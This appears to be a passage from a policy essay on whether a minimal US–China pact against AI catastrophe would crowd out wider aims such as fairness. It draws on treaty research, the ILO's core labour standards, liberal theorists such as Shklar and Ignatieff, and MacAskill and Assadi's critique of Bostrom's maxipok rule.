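In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) derive the trade-off from a mathematical model. A leading state chooses a coalition and tells its members how much effort to put into a shared good, such as clean air, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute. If any member cheats, the coalition stops producing the good for several periods. In the paper's worked example, a state of size *w* that makes an effort of *a* adds *w* × *a*^0.8 to the shared good and gives up *a*^1.05. Any state that makes an effort of 10 therefore gives up about 11.2.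 A state of size 0.85 gets about 5.4 of that back from its own contribution, while a state of size 0.02 gets only about 0.1. The small state has much more to gain by leaving the work to others, so smaller members drop out as the leader demands more effort.

However, Stone and colleagues also find cases where the trade-off disappears. They compare three imaginary worlds in which the states have the same total size but divide it differently. Every enlargement of the coalition forces the leader to demand less in one world and allows it to demand more in another. In the third, some enlargements lower the demand and others raise it. Adding a second large state raises the leader's best demand from 2.88 to 12.34, because all the members have more to lose if cooperation stops. Adding one last tiny state lowers it from 14.98 to 13.89.

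This is encouraging for a pact between the two leading AI powers, since each one's participation should make deeper restraint worthwhile for the other. But the states in the model differ only in size and all want the shared good equally. A large state that thinks the danger is exaggerated could still weaken the terms, as the lax state does in Underdal's setting.

The trade-off also depends on an agreement setting the same policy for every member, as Gilligan argued in 2004. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the leader in their model could get every country to join if it could set a separate quota for each. They consider this unrealistic because governments usually prefer general formulas to negotiating each country's share. Negotiators of an AI agreement might still find a general formula that requires less of countries with few advanced chips.

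Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed another way round the trade-off in 1998. A few committed states should start, then admit others in order of how much cooperation they want, beginning with the keenest. In the example of training limits, the strict and middle states could start alone with a limit of 5. If the lax state joined later, 5 would already be the rule, and either founder could veto any attempt to loosen it. If all three had started together, the limit would have been 9. Because the keenest outsiders join first, each newcomer also finds few allies for weakening what the founders agreed.

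Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compared this idea with the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. According to Stone and colleagues, their evidence suggests that gradual enlargement explains the deep integration of the European Union and of some environmental institutions. European cooperation began with six countries and a narrow subject, coal and steel, and later grew in membership and scope, so a narrow start evidently did not prevent deeper cooperation there. But the founders were unusually willing to cooperate, so they might have achieved deep integration even if they had admitted other countries sooner.

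This strategy works only if outsiders eventually want to join. Stone and colleagues note that European monetary union benefits only its participants, whereas lower carbon emissions also benefit countries that don't cut their own. Averting an AI catastrophe would likewise make a lax state safer whether or not it had helped. The founders would therefore have to offer something they could withhold, such as access to advanced chips, and hope that no outsider built a dangerous system in the meantime.

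Starting with a few committed countries may therefore work better for fairness than for survival. Ten countries that wanted to share some of their AI profits, or to restrict the use of AI to monitor employees, could do so and benefit even if nobody else joined. They would not have to wait for the United States and China to sign a survival pact, or stop when those two stopped. Their companies might complain about foreign competitors that faced no such rules, but that is a smaller problem than a catastrophe the ten could not prevent by themselves.

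Bernauer and colleagues studied how the features of environmental agreements affect participation by counting the countries that had ratified each of 211 treaties and protocols by 2006, allowing for how long each had been open. Specific numerical targets were associated with about 30 per cent fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement were each associated with about 6 per cent more, though these differences may be due to chance. Procedures for settling disputes were associated with 29 per cent more ratifications, assistance open to all members with 79 per cent more, and assistance reserved for developing countries with 648 per cent more.

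The last figure probably overstates the effect of assistance, since negotiators are most likely to offer it when they need developing countries to join. The finding on monitoring is also weaker than it looks, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had any monitoring or enforcement, not how strict it was. They accept that provisions with no real force would not deter countries from joining. If negotiators had already weakened the targets to attract members, the study would also understate how much demanding targets deter countries. Foreign inspectors in AI data centres would be far more intrusive than the reporting duties in many environmental treaties.

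The Kyoto Protocol shows how negotiators can soften the effect of targets. The statistical model predicted 64 ratifications from the protocol's features, but the data showed 109. The protocol set emission targets only for a listed group of countries, so many others could ratify it without promising a cut. Wide participation therefore does not mean that every member has accepted a demanding commitment.

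### Claiming success

An agreement might also limit ambition even if no one uses a veto, because governments like to announce that they have met their targets, and modest targets are the easiest to meet. Campaigners who want more then have to explain why an apparent success is inadequate.

Downs and colleagues described such a case in 1996, in a passage that Bernauer and colleagues quote. Governments around the Mediterranean removed any meaningful restrictions on dumping and left out enforcement to reach consensus on a plan to protect the sea. Pollution increased and dolphin hunting continued. Governments could claim to have kept to the plan while changing almost nothing. But this does not show that the plan prevented a better one, because governments that would not accept real restrictions in it might not have accepted them in any other form.

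A survival pact would be especially easy to call a success, because both powers could credit it with every year that passed without a catastrophe. If the public felt safer, reluctant governments would lose much of their reason to make further concessions, since fear had led them to negotiate. The limit on training might then stay the same even as the danger grew.

An agreement on survival alone could help or hinder fairness. Workers who lose their jobs to AI will not be satisfied with a treaty that only keeps them alive, and they may press harder for compensation once survival seems secure. But governments that no longer feel they are in an emergency may be less willing to respond. Experiments on partial success, and the later history of the ozone and test-ban treaties, offer some evidence about which reaction is more common.

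Negotiators can make premature claims of success harder by writing the next steps into the first agreement. If a pact requires its members to reconsider the training limit every two years and to begin talks on access to AI by a fixed date, a government that has only kept the original limit cannot say the work is finished. It could still refuse further commitments at the talks, but it would have to do so in public.

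### What happens to the standards outside the core

Choosing a few goals as essential can also lower the standing of the rest. Labour lawyers argued about this after the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a declaration on fundamental rights in 1998. The ILO is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set standards for work. According to the German foundation FES, it had adopted more than 180 conventions since 1919, and the declaration treats eight of them as core. Those eight cover freedom of association and collective bargaining, forced labour, child labour, and discrimination at work. Wages, working hours and social security remained outside the core.

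The declaration followed a quarrel over trade, in which some governments wanted to make access to their markets conditional on respect for labour standards. Howse (2005), in *Trade Policy and Labour Standards*, recounts that the ILO's governing body suspended discussion of trade sanctions in 1995. In 1998, the organisation instead declared that membership itself obliged governments to respect and promote the core standards, even if they had not ratified the conventions concerned. The declaration therefore covered more governments but a shorter list of commitments.

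The human rights lawyer Philip Alston objected to the result, fearing that a privileged core would push other labour rights into second place. In *‘Core Labour Standards’ and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime*, Alston (2006) also argued that the declaration relied on principles detached from the detailed standards that gave them meaning. A government could say it supported freedom of association while its laws fell short of the ILO convention on the subject. Implementation was largely voluntary, and Alston thought the new system settled too readily for promoting the principles. He wanted to repair the system by tying the principles to existing ILO standards, strengthening the follow-up procedure and monitoring how trade arrangements used the declaration.

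Brian Langille, a Canadian labour lawyer, replied in 2005 that the core was not an arbitrary selection, because the core rights help workers to obtain the others. Workers who can form a union and bargain collectively can win higher pay or shorter hours without an international convention on either. His argument differs from that of some philosophers, who defend a short list of human rights on the grounds that only a short list could win universal assent. In *Core Labour Standards and Human Rights in the Workplace*, Howard and Gereluk, writing from within the trade union movement, likewise call the standards fundamental to workers' ability to act at the workplace. Langille also thought that Alston had too favourable a view of the older system, in which governments could leave conventions unratified or ratify them and do little.

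The two lawyers were partly disagreeing about what would have happened without the declaration. The core lowered ambition if governments would otherwise have enforced the full range of conventions, but it may have saved the most useful ones from neglect if governments would have gone on ignoring most of them. *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion* notes that ILO assistance under the declaration can lead to legal reform in the areas the eight conventions cover. This favours the core, but it doesn't show whether wages and working hours received less attention as a result.

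Later developments give some support to each side. Many modern trade agreements include an increasingly broad range of labour standards, which is evidence against the idea that the core ended wider ambitions. The ILO also enlarged the core in 2022 by adding a safe and healthy working environment. But that took 24 years, and the core still excludes wages and hours. Bueno and Landau (2025), in *Enforcing Workers Rights in International Law*, still locate the universal core of workers' rights in the ILO's fundamental conventions and United Nations human rights conventions.

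Langille's defence would not easily extend to a survival pact on AI. The right to form a union lets workers demand things that the core leaves out, but a limit on training runs gives smaller countries or displaced workers no such means. Drafters could supply one without settling who gets what, for example by giving smaller states votes on the governing council or by publishing inspection reports that outsiders could use to press for changes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, the United States and China would have considerable control, through their council seats, over whether those demands were heard.

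## The case that survival and basic security are the proper limit

Some defenders of minimal agreements would not mind if those agreements never grew. They think people who disagree about how to live can fairly ask one another for protection against the worst evils, and that pressing for more is presumptuous or dangerous. The writers who developed this view were thinking about governments and the people they rule, and most of them wanted more than bare survival. Their arguments give strong reasons to deal with the worst evils first, but weaker reasons to stop there.

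### Shklar's liberalism of fear

The political theorist Judith Shklar thought that liberals spent too much effort imagining a good society and too little preventing a terrible one. In *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), she defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. Almost everyone condemns cruelty, but people disagree about how it ranks against other wrongs. A devout Christian may hate it and still consider pride worse, because pride rejects God. Shklar examined what follows from treating cruelty as the worst wrong, which no higher cause could excuse.

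In her later essay "The Liberalism of Fear", Shklar built a view of politics on this ranking. As Hall (2023) reconstructs her argument in *Complacent and Conservative*, its first premise is that every government coerces people and that those who hold power will probably abuse it, mostly at the expense of the poor and the weak. The second is that cruelty and the fear it causes are the greatest political evil, because frightened people cannot act freely. The third is that nearly everyone fears cruelty, so people with very different moral philosophies can oppose it without agreeing on a supreme good. Shklar concluded that politics should begin with damage control. In her view, governments should divide power and use force only under known laws, and citizens should form independent associations that can resist the government.

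Shklar found support for her suspicion of grander aims in Montaigne and Montesquieu, two French writers who loathed the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The conquerors talked of saving souls while they slaughtered people for gold. Montesquieu remarked bitterly that they had to deny their victims were human, since otherwise people might suspect the Spaniards were not Christian. In Shklar's reading, zeal for a noble cause made cruelty easier by giving the conquerors an excuse.

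But Shklar allowed some cruelty when it was necessary to prevent greater cruelty. This exception could become very wide under a survival pact, because a government could claim that almost any abuse was better than human extinction. Someone who shared Shklar's fears would therefore want limits on the pact's inspectors and the council that directs them. They would also consider a survival-only pact incomplete, since it would leave every government free to use AI to watch and intimidate its own citizens.

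Hall stresses that the liberalism of fear, which puts preventing cruelty first, still permits more ambitious aims, as long as people can achieve them without making cruelty and intimidation worse.

### Gray's defence of modus vivendi

The British philosopher John Gray defended modus vivendi in his 2000 book *Two Faces of Liberalism*. He described one liberal tradition, from Locke to Rawls, whose thinkers hope people will eventually agree on the best way to live or on the principles of justice. Thinkers in another, which he associated with Hobbes, look for terms on which people can live together in peace even if they never agree. Rawls saw a truce as a first step towards shared principles, but Gray thought peace between different ways of life was a worthy aim in itself.

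Gray's first premise is that people can flourish in many ways, and that reason cannot rank all of them. A monk and a merchant may both live well, but nobody can fully live both lives, and no common measure shows which is better. His second premise is that a theory of justice cannot be neutral in such conflicts, because people also disagree about which freedoms matter most when freedoms clash. His third is that nearly all ways of life have interests that peace protects. He concluded that political institutions should look for terms that different ways of life can accept, which will vary with circumstances. He still considered regimes that practised genocide, torture or religious persecution illegitimate, even if they maintained a stable truce.

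If reason cannot rank people's values, it is not obvious why peace should come before the others. Gray answered that peace need not be a supreme value, because it serves interests that almost everyone already has. His answer is especially convincing about extinction, which would end every way of life.

Gray's argument is a reason for each power not to insist that the other adopt its principles, but it gives them no reason to limit their treaty to survival. If the United States and China both want to avoid mass unemployment, they have the same kind of reason to agree on that as well.

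### Ignatieff's short list

The most detailed debate about where agreement should stop concerns human rights. In his Tanner Lectures at Princeton, *Human Rights as Politics, Human Rights as Idolatry*, Ignatieff (2000) advised activists to stop trying to derive rights from human dignity or sacredness, because such claims divide believers from non-believers and neither discussion nor compromise can settle them. He argued that people can agree that they need rights without agreeing why, because they can see from history what happens to people who have none. People who disagree about the good can still agree on what is "insufferably, unarguably wrong". He concluded that human rights could win universal assent only as a "thin" theory, covering the minimum conditions for any kind of life.

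In the lectures, this minimum centres on agency, which is roughly a person's ability to pursue harmless aims without interference. This is fairly broad, and Ignatieff describes women using rights to resist arranged marriage and exclusion from civic life. He set a narrower priority when he answered his critics in the book that followed, saying that activists should try to stop torture, beatings, killings, rape and assault, and to make ordinary people safer. He took his slogan from Shklar, his former teacher. He said his minimalism was not just a strategy but "the most we can hope for".

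Ignatieff concedes that even a thin theory may not win everyone's agreement, since a government that tortures its opponents is unlikely to welcome a rule against torture. He therefore asks whether victims want protection, rather than whether oppressors accept it. The drafters of a survival pact cannot do the same, because they need the signatures of the most powerful governments. Their advantage over human rights campaigners is that no government would gain from human extinction, as some do from torture. But a government that sincerely feared extinction might still be tempted to break a training limit in secret.

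Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, gives more practical reasons for limiting human rights to what a minimally decent life requires. International documents now go well beyond that, recognising rights to the highest attainable standard of health and to free higher education. Governments can meet a lower standard more easily, and people with different world-views are more likely to accept it. Simpson adds that it makes it easier to settle which rights count and exactly what each requires. He notes that a minimal standard need not produce a short list, because people may have many urgent needs.

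A limit of 10^24 operations on training runs is precise enough that inspectors could in principle establish whether a company had exceeded it. They could not check for "fair access to AI" until someone had defined it. But drafters can make distributive terms precise too. A duty to pay 1 per cent of AI revenue into a common fund is about as definite as a computing limit. Safety terms can also be vague, and a bare promise to avoid catastrophe is as vague as a promise to be fair. The need for precision is therefore a reason to write clear terms for both safety and money.

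### Cohen's two kinds of minimalism

In *Minimalism About Human Rights*, Cohen argues that Ignatieff conflates two kinds of minimalism. Justificatory minimalism is a way of defending human rights without relying on any one religion or philosophy, so that people from different traditions can accept them for their own reasons. Substantive minimalism limits the content of those rights to protection from interference, above all from bodily violence. Ignatieff infers the second from the first, and Cohen replies that it does not follow.

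Cohen's clearest example is the Universal Declaration of 1948. Its drafters set aside their differing reasons, yet their list included education, work, culture and political participation. Because the Declaration was not binding, governments risked little by accepting a broad text. However, the two human rights covenants that the United Nations adopted in 1966 are also broad, and they are binding treaties.

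Substantive minimalism looks more plausible if drafters treat each tradition as fixed and look only for what all of them already teach, which might be little more than a ban on violence. But traditions change. The Catholic Church used to teach that error had no rights and regarded religious toleration as a concession to political weakness. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, it reinterpreted its idea of human dignity and accepted religious freedom on principle. Drafters who had compared official doctrines twenty years earlier would have left religious freedom out.

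Cohen thinks that Confucians could similarly find their own reasons to support human rights, although the Confucian tradition has no concept of them. Confucian ethics stresses duties to family and community. People who are destitute, or who may be arrested at any moment, cannot reliably carry out those duties, so they can demand the protection they need to do so. Cohen claims only that Confucians could accept the rights without first becoming liberals. He leaves it to them to decide whether this is the best interpretation of Confucianism.

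Cohen therefore wants drafters to ask what standards every society should meet, and to let each tradition work out its own reasons for accepting them. He proposes that a society must treat everyone under its rule as a member whose interests count, which is less than full justice requires. In his view, an Islamic democracy that restricted who could hold office might be unjust without violating human rights. Outsiders should hesitate to impose a standard that a self-governing people rejects. But respect for self-government requires more than bodily security, because a people cannot govern itself unless its institutions represent its members' interests.

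The same distinction applies to a survival pact. Suppose Washington and Beijing both promised income support to workers who lose their jobs to AI. American officials might defend the promise as a way to preserve individual opportunity, and Chinese officials as a socialist duty. Neither government would have to accept the other's reason, or even discuss it. So their conflicting values alone do not show that they should agree on little.

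Negotiators may still be unable to agree on more than survival and basic security. Cohen models his standards on an imaginary agreement. Its parties know that traditions differ, but not what each tradition teaches or how much political support it has. Real negotiators know what they would give up under each clause. Reinterpreting their traditions will not settle a dispute over who gets the profits from AI, though a bargain might.

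Cohen mentions other reasons for a short list that do not depend on disagreement about values. One is that demanding standards may spread money and attention too thinly for anyone to monitor and enforce them. This seems a better argument for a narrow AI pact than Ignatieff's. A new inspectorate with few trained staff might fail at counting chips if it also had to audit income support in two countries. But that is a reason to give the audits to another body or postpone them, and the problem shrinks as the inspectorate gains staff and experience.

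Cohen accepts that bodily security may deserve priority, but he disputes the claim that people can hope for nothing more. He points out that hope differs from expectation, so someone may doubt that governments will ever go beyond the minimum and still reasonably work for more.

### Brown on lowered hopes

The political theorist Wendy Brown worries that people who believe the minimum is all they can hope for could help make that belief true. In *Lo Máximo que Podemos Esperar…*, a Spanish translation of her 2004 essay, Brown (2017) does not object to reducing torture and bloodshed. But she doubts that human rights activism does only that, since every effective political project has consequences that its supporters did not intend. If protection from suffering becomes the leading international project for justice, it may displace other projects for justice. It may also encourage people to think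 of themselves as individuals who need shelter from politics rather than as citizens choosing common goals.

Brown also points out that Ignatieff does not keep to his own minimum. Ignatieff says that civil and political freedoms are necessary for eventually achieving social and economic security, which sounds like the floor claim. But a condition can be necessary for a later goal without making that goal likely, and the same is true of survival.

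Whether activists for a minimum displace other projects is a factual question, and some history suggests that modest agreements can raise hopes. Ignatieff recounts that many states behind the Universal Declaration expected it to remain a set of pious clichés, and saw no contradiction between signing it and continuing oppression at home. In his account, its language then helped inspire the struggles against colonial rule and for civil rights in the United States. But those movements could draw on a text that proclaimed free speech and self-government. Campaigners for fairness would find little to quote in a treaty about training runs unless it also included wider aims, as the Helsinki Final Act did with its human-rights clauses.

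Shklar's defenders answer Brown more directly by arguing that some political hopes are dangerous. Hall discusses a similar complaint from the historian Samuel Moyn and the political theorist Katrina Forrester that the liberalism of fear narrowed liberal ambitions. Forrester adds that it weakened demands for redistribution. Hall replies that they take the value of more ambitious left-wing politics for granted and do not answer Shklar's reasons for thinking such politics would increase cruelty. An authority strong enough to divide the world's wealth from AI fairly would also be strong enough to keep that wealth or punish its critics.

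However, that danger comes from the power a project requires, and narrow aims sometimes require a lot of it. Ignatieff writes that NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999 in the name of human rights, and that the intervention unleashed the forced eviction of 800,000 people and the massacre of up to 10,000 of those who stayed. Brown cites the later invasion of Iraq as another war fought in the name of human rights. With AI, inspecting data centres worldwide could require far more coercion than running a voluntary fund for displaced workers, even though the fund has the broader purpose.

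A minimum may also be worth having because governments can enforce it. Ignatieff argues that they cannot intervene against every abuse, so they need criteria for choosing. Under the criteria that emerged in the 1990s, the abuses must be gross and systematic, they must threaten peace in the region, and force must have a real chance of stopping them. International courts also began to punish the worst crimes. The tribunal for Rwanda issued the first convictions under the Genocide Convention of 1948.

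Those convictions came half a century after the convention, and after other governments had stood by while 800,000 people, by Ignatieff's figure, died in Rwanda. He says Western countries could not identify a national interest pressing enough to justify the risk of sending troops. Meanwhile, European governments had accepted a court that could overrule their own courts on a much longer list of rights. Enforcement evidently depends on what powerful governments are willing to do as well as on how little a treaty requires. An AI survival pact might be better enforced than the Genocide Convention, because a catastrophe would threaten the enforcing governments themselves.

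### Moyn on inequality above the minimum

In his 2018 book *Not Enough*, Moyn asks what a guaranteed minimum leaves out. In a thought experiment that appears in New Humanist, he imagines Croesus, a king who owns everything but makes sure all his subjects have enough. Even perfect respect for human rights would permit this world, because human rights give people equal status but don't limit the gap between rich and poor. According to *Shaming Human Rights*, a critical review of the book from the Jean Monnet Program, Moyn's first moral claim is that a vast gulf between the richest and the rest would be unacceptable even if everyone lived in freedom and dignity with enough to meet their needs.

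Suppose a decent life requires an income of 10. Three people with incomes of 10, 10 and 10,000 all meet that standard, and so do three people with 30 each. A survival-only pact would permit even more inequality, because it would not guarantee anyone an income of 10. One company could own every advanced AI system and leave everyone else to live on whatever it chose to give them, without breaking any limit on AI training.

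Moyn's example shows that a minimum is incomplete, but not that it stops anyone from seeking equality. The same standard is compatible with incomes of 30 each, just as a ban on torture is compatible with any tax rate. Moyn's historical claim is also modest. According to a review in Inference, he argues that human rights language may not have caused economic inequality, but did little to prevent it. To show that the minimum acts as a ceiling, he would also need something like Brown's argument that campaigns for the minimum draw people away from campaigns for equality.

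Shklar's work suggests another reply, which is that Croesus's subjects have reason to be afraid. If he can stop feeding a family that offends him, they depend on his goodwill even while they eat well. Hall reports that in a 1991 lecture, Shklar objected to any concentration of social power that made people fear losing work, health care or education. She wanted to reduce every form of social inequality unless this would lead to greater cruelty. She could therefore condemn Croesus's world without treating equal wealth as a separate ideal.

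But this reply makes the minimum much larger, since protecting people from fear would then require governments to spread economic power. It also doesn't fully answer Moyn's objection. If the law gave Croesus's subjects incomes that he could never take away, they would have less to fear, but he would still be far richer than them. Moyn would object to that gap, while Shklar would object only if Croesus's wealth still let him intimidate people.

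Moyn also doubts that a minimum can last when governments neglect inequality. In the Antidote Zine interview *Enough Is Not Enough*, he says that people angry about stagnant incomes and growing wealth gaps have been electing populist leaders, who then violate human rights. This is a broad causal claim, and people also vote for populists for other reasons. If he is right, though, a survival pact could be vulnerable in the same way. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that saw no reason to honour a treaty with no visible benefit to them. Or they might demand a stricter limit on the technology that had replaced them.

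## How much is lost if agreement stops at survival

The ceiling claim, that a survival pact makes wider agreement less likely, would matter little if all the futures in which people survive were about equally good. Suppose the pact lowers the chance of wider agreement from 24 to 15 per cent, as in an earlier example, and each future is scored from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best people could realistically achieve. If wider agreement would raise the score from 0.80 to 0.82, the expected loss is 0.09 × 0.02, or about 0.002. If it would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected loss is 0.09 × 0.5, or 0.045, which is twenty-five times as much.

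### Bostrom's rule and the assumption behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, maxipok, that would let negotiators ignore such differences. Under this rule, described in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom argues that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in the risk is enormously valuable because humanity's entire future is at stake. Negotiators who followed the rule would give up any clause about fairness if that made catastrophe slightly less likely.

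MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that following Maxipok can make the future worse. They imagine that small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and that governments could remove the danger by forming a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, so someone following Maxipok would support it. But the new government would permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and tighten its control over citizens, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable from then on. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, its expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it.

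MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into existential impact and trajectory impact. Existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value the future would have had without the action, which here is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Trajectory impact is the new chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the future's value, which here is 1 × −0.05 = −0.05. The total is −0.04. Maxipok is based only on existential impact, so it is reliable only if trajectory impact is always small.

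Trajectory impact would be small under an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, that futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one nearly the best possible, and nobody can bring about anything in between. A survival pact that kept humanity out of the bad cluster would then put it in the good one, leaving little for wider agreement to improve. Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously in value. He also offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one hypothetical example of a world government does not refute it. But maxipok would be a poor rule if real choices often had large effects on how good a surviving future was.

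### Three arguments for two clusters

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Societies without a dictator could also make moral mistakes, put self-interest first or find that earlier decisions had limited their options.

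Great wealth might still lead people to do good, because one person can enjoy only so many houses and holidays. Someone with a galaxy to spend might devote nearly all of it to moral goals, even if she cared about them only slightly. But some selfish desires have no such limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral goals can also be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi imagine believers building endless temples to a favoured god. Rawls's history of toleration gives some hope that values improve as people live together, but his account relies on free institutions, which a dictator could abolish.

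The next argument is that a nearly ideal future is easy to reach because value has a fairly low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, very little suffering and a restored natural environment. Common sense suggests that this is close to the best possible future, and that it would seem mad to swap it for a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. If that is right, survivors could get close to the limit in many different ways.

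MacAskill and Assadi answer that the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving societies to approach it, yet high enough that the present world is still far below it. Such a limit would also make the importance of what people do today depend on how well ancient or alien civilisations lived, since their happiness would count towards the same total. MacAskill and Assadi's most serious objection is that badness seems to have no such limit, because ten times as much torture seems about ten times as bad. Surviving futures could then range from wonderful to appalling, and even a tiny chance of vast suffering could make survival worse than extinction in expectation.

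This objection is weaker if mass suffering is very unlikely. A low limit might then make most surviving futures similar in value, and little would be lost by stopping at survival. But a survival-only pact does nothing to make mass suffering unlikely, since it leaves governments free to treat their own people as they like.

Two clusters could also form if the best uses of resources were vastly better than the rest. If one use of energy created a thousand times as much value as almost anything else people were likely to do with it, a civilisation that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much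 more slowly than the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that people would give up ten years at their happiest for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience. They remain undecided about whether the best uses are vastly better.

Even if the claim is true, different groups may control different shares of the world's resources. If the people who use resources best control 30 per cent of them, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the maximum, which is in neither cluster. This reply works best when there are few groups. With many thousands, good and bad choices might average out, so that most surviving futures had similar values. If two AI powers divided the future between them, their choices would not average out in this way, and the future's value could depend heavily on each power's share and how each used it.

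MacAskill and Assadi add that someone unsure whether futures form two clusters or a smooth spread should expect some to fall in between. They admit this is too quick, because the two-cluster theory could still dominate the calculation if the stakes were much higher when it was true. But giving a theory extra weight for its high stakes is a problem, because someone can always propose a more extreme theory with higher stakes.

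### What could become permanent

Surviving futures might differ for a while and then grow alike. If so, an unfair settlement would harm the people who lived under it but have little effect on the long run. MacAskill and Assadi think that some differences could last indefinitely, for two main reasons. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that humans can. Rulers could have an AGI system enforce a constitution. The system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original ones. The other is space settlement. Star systems may be so far apart that whoever holds one can defend it against a much stronger attacker. The first division of territory could then last, along with each group's values and form of government.

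Choices made well before then could matter too. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to stay in power for good. MacAskill and Assadi list other early choices that could have permanent effects, including the goals of the first human-level AI systems, the legal status of digital minds, the rules for dividing up space, and whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic.

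They also list the design of the first global governing institution, and a survival pact could create one. The council that Scher and colleagues propose might start with authority over only training runs and chips, but later governments might find it easier to give it new powers than to create a rival body. The council's voting rules could then outlast the emergency that justified them.

Philosophers disagree about how likely lock-in is. In a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of improving values and institutions would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill thought lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. But MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return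 for all intelligent life on Earth at only 1 to 5 per cent, so lock-in could be more likely than that and still improbable. An AGI system that kept learning might also come to interpret its constitution differently, which would make even an enforced settlement less permanent than its designers intended.

### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates what is at stake by multiplying the chance of survival by the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Survival here means that nothing happens this century to make the future almost worthless, and MacAskill thinks the chance of that is above 0.8. He thinks the expected value of the future given survival is less than 0.1 of the value of the best feasible future.

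If the chance of survival is 0.8 and the value of the future given survival is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Raising the chance of survival to 0.9 adds 0.01, while raising the value given survival to 0.2 adds 0.08, eight times as much. If the chance of survival starts at 0.3, the same two increases add 0.01 and 0.03, so improving the value given survival still adds more, but only three times as much.

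| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value | Gain from adding 0.1 to survival | Gain from adding 0.1 to value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The same increase matters more when it goes to the lower number. The estimate of 0.1 for value therefore matters as much as the odds of survival, and it is at least as hard to defend. MacAskill points out in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that medieval peasants might have thought today's rich countries were a paradise, although those countries are far from perfect. What people now call utopia may likewise be a small fraction of what is possible.

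But such a low estimate is easiest to defend if a good civilisation twenty times as large is about twenty times as valuable. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill himself was uncomfortable with the implication that a 10 per cent chance of the larger civilisation, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the smaller one. People who reject that gamble may put the value given survival well above 0.1.

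The same multiplication shows how much harm a pact can do and still be worth signing. A pact that raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth signing unless it lowers the value given survival by more than 11 per cent. If it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.4, the value could fall by up to 25 per cent. These limits are the same whether the value starts at 0.1 or 0.5. The imaginary world government was a bad bargain because it reduced the risk by only one percentage point. When the danger is large, the ceiling claim is usually a better reason to improve a survival pact than to reject it.

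### What the multiplication leaves out

The sum compares equal improvements but leaves out how hard each is to achieve. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, gives a rough guess that improving the futures in which we survive is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel out. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for AI rights or space usually need many governments to agree, and some people would be worse off under them.

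MacAskill expects survival to attract more help as the danger becomes obvious, because most people badly want to live. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, and from this he calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Replying to his post, Rohin Shah said that people often fail to protect themselves when doing so takes foresight, and that they spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing. If Shah is right, even a survival pact will need determined advocates, who may have little time for wider aims.

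A limit on dangerous training runs has to be in place before they start, while a tax on AI profits can often wait, unless the owners become too powerful to tax in the meantime. Forethought concedes that work on improving the future may take years to pay off, and superintelligence might already exist by then.

The chance of survival and the value of the future given survival may also be correlated. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19 per cent of the best. A badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. Averaged over the two worlds, the future given survival is worth 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95 per cent.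 The expected value of the future they saved is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 per cent.

A commenter called Larks objected that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so a world that needs saving might have a better future than a safer world under one ruler. MacAskill was torn, but doubted that the benefits of competition would carry over to a world with AGI. A survival pact might make later fairness easier if its inspectors learn to work together, as the floor claim predicts, or harder if its council suppresses competition and dissent.

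### Lower odds and wider definitions

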